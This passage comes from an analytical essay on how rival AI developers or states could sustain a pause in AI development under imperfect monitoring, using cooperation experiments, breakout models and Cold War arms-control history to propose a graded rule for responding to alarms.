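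Adding parties makes cooperation harder even when signals are accurate. *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) compared groups of two to nine players in Düsseldorf, with payoffs set so that a lone defector gained the same amount in a group of any size. Pairs cooperated 57% of the time and groups of nine only 13%. Pairs and groups of three cooperated more with practice, but larger groups did not, and they lost almost all their cooperation within the first minute of a game. The researchers attribute this to players' growing uncertainty about what so many others would do.

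Those players had no false alarms. If monitoring is private and 90% accurate, each party to a two-party pause gets a false alarm in 10% of the rounds in which everyone complies. With five parties, each gets at least one in 34% of such rounds. Players in the larger Düsseldorf groups could see how many others were cooperating but not who had defected, so they couldn't respond to the defector alone. Monitoring that identifies the violator would let developers respond to that company without ending the pause for everyone.

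In a second version of the experiment, players could choose any level of cooperation from none to full, and they cooperated much less. Martínez-Martínez and Normann suggest that the intermediate options led conflicts to escalate instead of letting cooperation build gradually. This counts against a speed limit on AI development because a developer can exceed it by a little, although it does reduce the temptation to cheat.

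It is harder to say how the results change when the rivals are organisations. A company's staff may start training runs without authorisation, which is a reason to forgive violations the company can explain. But a company also has analysts who can look for weaknesses in a rival's response rule. Large stakes make it more worthwhile to look for a way round the rule. They do not by themselves change how much retaliation is needed, because that depends only on the ratio of the cost of restraint to its benefit.

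### A lead that cannot be recovered

In the formula for required retaliation, δ is the chance of another round. For a pause, it can also stand for the chance that a response in the next round will still matter to the rival. Suppose a violation has a 50% chance of giving B a lead that A can no longer threaten. With g = 2/9, as in the Tokyo experiment, and δ cut from 29/30 to 0.5, the required retaliation becomes

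- at p = 0.9, w = (2/11) / (0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.45
- at p = 0.7, w = (2/11) / (0.5 × 0.4), or about 0.91.

Both figures are nearly double those for the longer horizon, but the effect on leniency is much greater when signals are poor.

| δ | Alarms let pass at p = 0.9 | Alarms let pass at p = 0.7 | Minimum accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 76% | 53% | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 72% | 43% | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 9% | 0.68 |
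| 0.25 | 9% | no equilibrium | 0.86 |

These figures probably understate the problem, because a lasting lead also makes cheating more attractive. If g rises to 1 while δ is 0.5, even a party with perfect monitoring has to retaliate after every violation to deter cheating, and with imperfect monitoring that is not enough.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works out how this horizon might shrink during a pause between two countries. The follower starts six months behind the leader and gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, catching up takes 12 months, because there is less and less left to copy. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months. Two years into the pause, a secret programme would need only 5.7 months to catch up.

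In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks out and the other doesn't respond. A 32% chance of detection before the follower catches up is enough to deter a breakout, because breaking out then gives an average of 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, the same as pausing. As the time available for detection shrinks, monitors have to work faster to keep that chance at 32%.

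| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Longest average time to detection that still deters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 31 months |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 months |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 months |

Given what monitoring costs in the example, the countries would pay for an average detection time of 18 months but not for a shorter one. They can therefore sustain the pause only until month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, they could sustain it until month 31.8. Both periods are shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China.

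Gan assumes that every finding is true, so there are no false alarms and leniency has no benefit in the model. If the leader let half of the findings pass, it would need twice as many to deter the follower, which has the same effect as doubling the price of monitoring. In Gan's example, that increase rules out the agreement from the start. False alarms would also make deterrence harder. If a complying follower had a 20% chance of a false finding that restarted the race, the chance of catching a real violation would have to rise from 32% to about 45%.

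The payoffs and the cost of monitoring are illustrative, so the months are not forecasts. The way the horizon shrinks applies more generally, as long as chips keep accumulating during the pause. An agreement that also limited new chips would slow the shrinking.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for two companies. (Fudenberg also worked on the Harvard experiment.) In the model, each company chooses how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed pace. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each company sees the other's progress only after a delay. A company that breaks the agreement uses the delay to build a lead, which it keeps even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out.

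How much delay the companies can tolerate depends on how dangerous racing is. For illustration, suppose full-speed development raises a company's own profits at a rate of 50% a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 25% a year, the safe pace is half of full speed, and the companies discount future profits at 30% a year. The model then gives the following limits on delay.

| Yearly rate of disaster once AI is ahead of safety research | Longest delay at which both keep to the safe pace |
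|---|---|
| below 12.5% | none, they always race |
| 13% | about 3 months |
| 15% | about 14 months |
| 20% | about 4½ years |
| 25% or more | any delay |

A small disagreement about the danger can matter more than a large improvement in monitoring. A developer that puts the risk at 20% may think a yearly inspection is enough, while a rival that puts it at 13% would cheat between inspections.

### If leads are small or short-lived

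The case for leniency is much stronger if a violation gains the rival little. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. Once the follower is in front, it has nobody to copy and must rely on its own research, which runs at only 13% of the leader's speed. The violation does lasting damage only if the follower can use its temporary lead for something decisive. The leader is less protected if the two are nearly equal. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

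A rival's lead may also be short-lived. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on role-playing games in which the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events. This is weak evidence about real theft, because the players may only have been acting out what they already expected. But if secrets leak that easily, a secret training run would not keep a rival ahead for long. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) add in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that if a country that is behind is not very capable, or the two sides are only moderately hostile, that country may not use a risky technology until it catches up. A missed violation by such a country would do less harm.

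A party has to weigh this small loss against the harm of ending a pause that was working. In the earlier example, only about a third of alarms were true. Leaving deterrence aside, A should let a single alarm pass unless missing a real violation would do more than twice as much harm as ending the pause by mistake. A second, independent alarm made a violation 81% likely. A should then respond if missing a violation would do even a quarter as much harm as ending the pause by mistake.

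The harm from ending a pause by mistake depends on what the pause achieves. In Gan's scenario, the probability of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race and 7% if they first pause for two years and use the time for safety research. But the 7% is based on the assumption that the danger is over once the first country finishes developing its AI. If the second country's development remains dangerous until it too has finished, the probability after the pause is 79%. Ending the pause over a false alarm would therefore do great harm under the first assumption but make little difference under the second.

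A more basic objection to carrying over the laboratory results is that a race to very powerful AI may not be a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats it as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather pause than race as long as it is confident that the other is pausing. If that is right, A doesn't need to threaten B to keep it from cheating. The main danger is then that one side wrongly believes the other is racing, and leniency protects against that. The highest-risk row in the table above has a similar implication, since both companies keep to the safe pace there however long the delay.

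*The Manhattan Trap* also argues that the benefits of a treaty on superintelligence are so large that states would accept a fairly high risk of revealing sensitive information. This would ease the conflict between access and secrecy. However, a government can't see how its rival weighs the dangers of superintelligence against the rewards of building it. If the government assumes they are in a trust dilemma but the rival is in fact tempted to cheat, the rival can exploit its leniency.

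### When more information adds risk

Monitoring a pause would reveal both whether a rival has complied and how advanced it is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, analyse how knowing a rival's progress affects a race without an agreement. Two states compete to build a dangerous technology, and each can improve its chance of winning by spending less on safety. The winner then uses the technology, and the less it has spent on safety, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that harms both.

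Learning the rival's capability has two opposite effects. States compete less if they find they are far apart, because extra effort is unlikely to change who wins, but they cut safety to get ahead if they find they are nearly level. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive small leads are. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and the states are highly hostile, public information is riskier than private information only when a performance lead of 0.1 gives the leading state more than about a 65% chance of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly suggests that a front-runner may be more inclined to race if it knows what building superintelligence would take.

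The historical cases in the 2023 article show both kinds of danger. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961, it had learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles to its own 40. Accurate information had a similar effect after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. The United States saw how advanced its rival was, sped up its own satellite programme and launched a satellite four months later. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since many other things drove both races.

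This is a reason to separate information about compliance from information about capabilities, especially when rivals are close. An inspector could report that a developer had kept within its limits without publishing how good its latest AI system was. This model has no agreement to break, so it does not show that better information about compliance carries the same risk.

Faster monitoring can also make a pause harder to start. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies deciding when to stop development for good, each suspecting that the other might never stop. They could agree to stop on the same day. But each would rather continue until it has confirmation that the other has really stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. Faster news makes this problem worse because a company loses less by waiting. But very fast news also lets a company safely stop first, because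 a willing rival will soon see this and follow.

If a unit of time in the numerical example is a year and each company sees about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, a joint stop is possible when news takes more than about 28 months to arrive on average. With delays between about 7 and 28 months, both companies race until disaster strikes. With shorter delays, cooperation becomes possible again. This reversal happens only when the companies put the chance of a willing rival between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster monitoring does not cause this harm. The result is therefore a warning about moderate improvements in monitoring between rivals with almost no trust. It also depends on stopping being permanent, while a conditional pause can end.

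### An experiment framed as an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play rival technology companies online. In each round, each player in a pair chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more points. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, whereas players typically earned one or two points in a round. But the winner could lose everything to an accident, and the chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

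In this game, a single unsafe choice could decide the winner. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose safe development would tie and get 59 points each. A player who chose unsafe development once, against a rival that never did, would win the prize and expect about 103 points when the maximum risk was 60%, or 99 when it was 90%. The rival could catch up by making an unsafe choice of its own, but only if another round followed.

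People often chose unsafe development in every treatment. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no measurable difference, although two players who always chose unsafe development would expect only about 27 points each at 60% and 7 at 90%. This may be because one unsafe choice in nine rounds added about 7 percentage points to the risk of an accident in the 60% treatment and 10 in the 90% treatment, a small difference next to a prize of 100 points.

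The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's last move. When two players were level and the first had just played safe, the odds that the first would choose unsafe development next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen safe development, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048) in one analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the estimated effect of being further behind was in the opposite direction.

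Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses before collecting their data, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. Players also saw each other's moves without error, and no experiment set in an AI race seems to have combined a lasting lead with unreliable signals yet. Still, the players' tendency to copy an unsafe move resembles tit-for-tat, under which one false alarm can set off a long cycle of retaliation. Developers who want to be more lenient than tit-for-tat would probably have to commit to this before the first alarm, because they will fear falling behind most just after it.

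## What would a response rule that uses both look like?

Before the first alarm, two parties could commit to a series of responses, from asking a question to fully resuming training, and agree on the evidence each response requires. Under such a rule, a single alarm would lead A to look more closely but not to restart training.

### What a second check adds

In the earlier example, a rival breaks the pause in 5% of periods, monitors detect 90% of violations, and 10% of compliant periods set off a false alarm. A single alarm then means a 32% chance of a violation. A could buy a monitor that raises false alarms in only 1% of compliant periods. Or it could keep its current monitor, run a second check after each alarm, and act only if that check also indicates a violation. The table compares these options over 10,000 periods, 500 of which contain a violation.

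| What A acts on | Violations acted on | Compliant periods acted on | Chance that A is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| One alarm from the better monitor | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| Two independent checks that agree | 405 | 95 | 81% |
| Two checks, the second repeating a quarter of false alarms | 405 | 238 | 63% |
| Two checks, the second repeating half of false alarms | 405 | 475 | 46% |
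| Two checks that always give the same answer | 450 | 950 | 32% |

An independent second check helps almost as much as a tenfold cut in false alarms, and A needs it only after the 1,400 alarms. If the second check finds nothing, the chance of a violation drops back to 5%, where it stood before the alarm, and A can close the matter. However, A then misses 19% of violations instead of 10%. If a missed violation continues, A will probably catch it in the next period, so the result is mostly a delay, but A may never detect a violation that ends within one period.

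The lower rows show how quickly the benefit shrinks when the checks share a source of error. A power meter and a satellite's heat sensor would both react to a heavy round of safety testing, so their agreement would be weak evidence that B was training a new model. Interviews with staff would fail for different reasons. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers of verification so that each could confirm compliance separately, but an innocent activity could still trigger false alarms in two of them at once. The parties could check for this by running permitted work at a test site and recording which checks it sets off.

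Officials are likely to overrate agreement between related sources. Bao and colleagues cite studies from other settings in which people struggled to draw correct inferences from correlated information. A rule that lists beforehand which pairs of sources count as independent would protect against this error.

### Does waiting for confirmation weaken deterrence?

This rule deters a rival as well as a single alarm does, even though A acts on fewer violations. Deterrence depends on how much more often A retaliates after a violation than after compliance, and that difference is 80 percentage points in both cases (90% minus 10% for a single alarm, 81% minus 1% for two independent checks). A therefore doesn't need to respond more harshly to each finding, and it retaliates by mistake in 1% of compliant periods instead of 10%. With the payoffs from the Tokyo experiment, long-run cooperation rises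 from about 97.1% to 99.7%, close to what a single signal with 99% accuracy would achieve. If the second check repeats half of the false alarms, cooperation is about 98.5%.

The two differences are equal only because both error rates are 10%. Suppose that monitors of small-scale research detect 20% of violations and raise false alarms in 2% of compliant periods. If A waits for this weak signal to appear twice, as it would under tit-for-two-tats, the difference falls from 18 percentage points to 4, and the penalty must be about four and a half times as large. If A instead follows the first alarm with an inspection that is right 90% of the time, the difference stays at nearly 18 points. When the signal is weak, A therefore does better to check it with stronger evidence than to wait for it to repeat.

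Confirmation also takes time, which matters most if a violation can give B a lasting lead. In the earlier calculation with the Tokyo payoffs, A needed a retaliation intensity of 0.45 when a response in the next round had a 50% chance of still mattering to B. If the second check takes another round and cuts that chance to 25%, the required intensity rises to 0.91, and A can forgive almost nothing. When a lasting lead is possible, a fast inspection may therefore be more useful than a thorough one.

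### The steps

The rule below has four responses and a way to return to the pause. The deadlines are illustrative, and the probabilities assume independent checks that are each right 90% of the time.

| Step | What triggers it | Chance of a violation | What B could gain by stopping just short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, with an answer due in a week | One alarm | 32% | Anything it can do without setting off an alarm |
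| Inspection within two more weeks | No answer that A can check | About 32% | Up to a week of forbidden work, followed by a good excuse |
| Partial resumption by A | Inspectors confirm the violation, or B refuses them | 81%, or about 74% after a refusal | Up to three weeks of work, if B can hide the traces |
| Full resumption by A | A third independent source agrees, and B does not stop | 97% | A continuing violation that helps B more than A's partial response hurts it |
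| Return to the pause | B has stopped, and two independent checks find nothing | 5% | Whatever it built or learned |

Later steps need better evidence because taking them by mistake does more harm. Let c be the harm from taking a step by mistake, divided by the harm from failing to take it when B has cheated. Leaving deterrence aside, the step is worthwhile when the chance that B has cheated exceeds c/(1 + c). If c is 1/20 for a query, 1/4 for an inspection, 2 for a partial resumption and 10 for a full one, the thresholds are about 5%, 20%, 67% and 91%. The evidence in the table is strong enough to exceed each threshold.

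Baker and colleagues describe a similar sequence for ambiguous findings, with more detail on the steps between the query and the response. Monitors would first ask for clarification and then investigate the suspicious site more intensively, for example by sampling more of its chips or interviewing more of its staff. The burden of such an investigation gives the inspected side a reason to keep its records in order. If doubt remained, the two sides could let the tests reveal more than a yes or no, or allow more people to examine the site's declarations.

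Refusing inspection is also evidence of a violation, but its strength depends on how often compliant parties would refuse. If 60% of violators and 10% of compliant parties would turn inspectors away after an alarm, a refusal raises the chance of a violation from 32% to 74%. If instead 30% of compliant parties would refuse, to protect secrets, the chance rises only to 49%, which is too low to justify a partial resumption. Agreeing in advance on what inspectors may see gives compliant parties less reason to refuse, which makes a refusal stronger evidence of a violation.

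The gap a rival could best exploit is the three weeks between an alarm and an inspection. With 10,000 H100s running at full theoretical speed, it could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations and remove the evidence before inspectors arrived, but it could not finish a run of 10²⁷. The parties could close the gap by switching off the suspect cluster until the inspection is over, which Baker and colleagues list as an emergency measure because of its high economic cost. About two in three shutdowns ordered after a single alarm would hit a rival that had complied, so a shutdown makes sense only when a short delay could be decisive.

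A rival could also cheat briefly, answer the query convincingly, stop, and start again a few months later. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to deter a rival from committing several ambiguous violations that add up to a significant one. A simpler safeguard is to record all alarms, including those B has explained, and to send inspectors automatically after, say, four alarms in ten periods.

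### Partial resumption and the way back

With the Tokyo payoffs and 90% accuracy, A needs a retaliation intensity of only about 0.24. Under generous tit-for-tat, A would restart all its paused work after roughly one finding in four, chosen at random. It could instead restart about a quarter of that work after every confirmed finding. This has the same average effect on B if the harm to B is proportional to the amount of work restarted. A government can also explain this response to its public much more easily.

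Partial responses can let a conflict escalate, as intermediate levels of cooperation seem to have done in the Düsseldorf experiment. The agreement should therefore fix the size of A's partial response in advance, rather than leave A to choose it during a dispute. It should also say that an announced response does not count as a new violation. Otherwise A's partial restart could start the kind of cycle of retaliation that two tit-for-tat players get stuck in.

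A can use the same arithmetic to decide when to end a response as when to start one. Each independent check that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of a violation by nine if it sounds an alarm and divides them by nine if it finds nothing. Starting from 81%, one clean check lowers the chance that B is still cheating to 32%, and a second lowers it to 5%. A can promise to stop training again at that point, which gives B a reason to end the violation and admit inspectors. B may still have a better model than before, so the agreement might require B to stay paused longer than A.

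Suppose two honest parties each check the other once a month. One of them will send a mistaken query about every five months. Even if all false alarms reach the inspectors, a mistaken partial resumption will happen only about once every four years. But if inspections wrongly confirm half of the false alarms, one will happen about every ten months. That is too often for a pause that must last for years, and buying a more independent inspection would then do more good than further patience.

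### When is an explanation worth believing?

The query takes little effort, but it helps only if the answer is informative. In Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment, cooperation under noise lasted only if players could keep talking. The 458 participants in Konstanz played games in which each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. In the noisy treatments, signals were wrong 10% of the time. Some pairs could not talk, some could chat for two minutes before the first round, and others could do that and also chat for 40 seconds before every later round. The figures below are from the 2018 working paper and cover the last three games under private monitoring.

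| Share who cooperated | No chat | Chat at the start | Chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first round | 43% | 96% | 98% |
| After cooperating and seeing a bad signal | 43% | 59% | 73% |
| After defecting and seeing a bad signal | 4% | 7% | 37% |

Over 11 rounds, cooperation fell by 36 percentage points among pairs who could chat only at the start and by 12 among those who could keep talking. Over all seven games, it fell by 35 points and by less than one point, respectively. The last row of the table is the most relevant to restoring a pause. Once both sides seemed to be defecting, players who could not talk at that moment almost never tried cooperating again, while those who could talk did so more than a third of the time. That estimate has a standard error of 11 points, but the gap is large.

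Before the first round, nearly every pair discussed cooperating, but hardly any discussed how to respond to a bad signal. Dvorak and Fehrler think this omission plausibly explains why cooperation declined when players could not talk again. A graded rule would specify the response in advance. Players who could keep talking seem to have managed without such a rule. After a first bad signal, they compared signals and payoffs, expressed disappointment and sometimes accused each other of cheating, but they rarely threatened punishment.

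Players' denials were informative but far from reliable. In 31% of cases where a player's partner had received a bad signal, the player claimed to have cooperated, and three-quarters of those claims were true. If players cooperated in 90% of rounds, about half of all bad signals would be false, so a denial would have raised the chance that the player had cooperated from about half to three-quarters. Players who received a bad signal mentioned it less than half of the time.

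It is less clear which part of the conversation helped. In later rounds, small talk predicted whether players cooperated next, but messages that shared information did not. The researchers did not control what players said, so these are only correlations. The experiment supports regular contact more firmly than any particular procedure for exchanging evidence.

The players in Nottingham could only state which move they had meant to make. Arechar and colleagues found that at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2, these messages raised intended cooperation in the first round from 47% to 60%. At a ratio of 1.5, intended cooperation was 28% with messages and 39% without, a marginally significant difference. When a partner's claim conflicted with their action, players' next move matched the claim only 34% of the time. In the experiment by Rand and colleagues, where a computer revealed the partner's true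 intention, players' next move matched that intention 82% of the time when it conflicted with the action. An approval log for training runs could therefore be far more useful than a minister's assurance, if the other side trusts the log.

Under two of the main strategies found in Nottingham, players waited for a second defection before punishing, and under one of these they waited only if the partner claimed to have meant well. In a pause, treating denials more gently than admissions would teach developers to deny everything. A party that discovers an unauthorised run, reports it before anyone asks and shuts it down should face an inspection but no partial resumption. If a party denies a run that inspectors then find, the response should skip to the later steps.

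*Communication in Repeated Games Under Private Monitoring* reports nearly the opposite pattern to the Nottingham results. In its experiment, communication raised cooperation when the return to cooperation was low and had no significant effect when it was high. Players reported what they had seen of their partner, mostly truthfully. The two experiments differ in other ways, but one possible reason for the contrast is that reports of evidence still help when rivals are so tempted to cheat that declarations of good intentions no longer do. If so, A's query should name the site, the date and the reading that caused the alarm, so that B can answer the evidence. Intelligence agencies will resist this when the details would expose a source, which is another reason to rely on jointly operated monitors where possible.

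### Who asks the questions

Someone has to receive the queries and judge the answers. Baker and colleagues note that studies of arms control favour permanent consultative commissions for this, and quote one from 1985 that recommends a body of experts working "entirely on the side of preserving agreements". Daley proposes a technical secretariat that both governments would control. It would compare records of chip use with other evidence and request access when something looked wrong. The parties would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach.

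The United States and the Soviet Union created such a body in 1972. Their Standing Consultative Commission met in private to deal with questions about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. In 1973, the United States noticed that the Soviet Union was building extra silos of a new design at its missile sites. Silos for additional missiles would have broken the interim agreement, but Soviet officials said these were launch-control posts. American intelligence kept watching, and the United States closed the matter in 1977 after later evidence fitted the explanation. The United States could accept the explanation because it could test it against evidence that the Soviet Union did not supply.

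A decade later, the commission failed to resolve a similar question. In 1983, American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. The Soviet Union said this one was for tracking objects in space, but the United States rejected that explanation. The dispute continued until 1989, when the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the radar broke the treaty.

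Both governments knew the radar existed but disagreed about its purpose, much as two parties to a pause might agree that a cluster is busy but disagree about what it is doing. The commission could settle nothing without both sides' consent. In a graded rule, the inspection deadline prevents this kind of stalemate, because the process moves to the next step if a party neither explains itself nor admits inspectors in time. The United States had time to argue for six years because the radar was not yet working, but a training run may take only weeks.

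Washington and Beijing have taken a small step towards a body of this kind. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that it was unclear at the time which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose. The Chinese government's statement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, describes the channel in almost the same words and adds no detail.

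The two governments could use this channel for queries, the first step of the rule. The later steps would also require a limit that both have accepted, a deadline for answers and a right to inspect, but neither side's published wording includes any of these. Dvorak and Fehrler's results are a reason to use the channel regularly, not only in emergencies.
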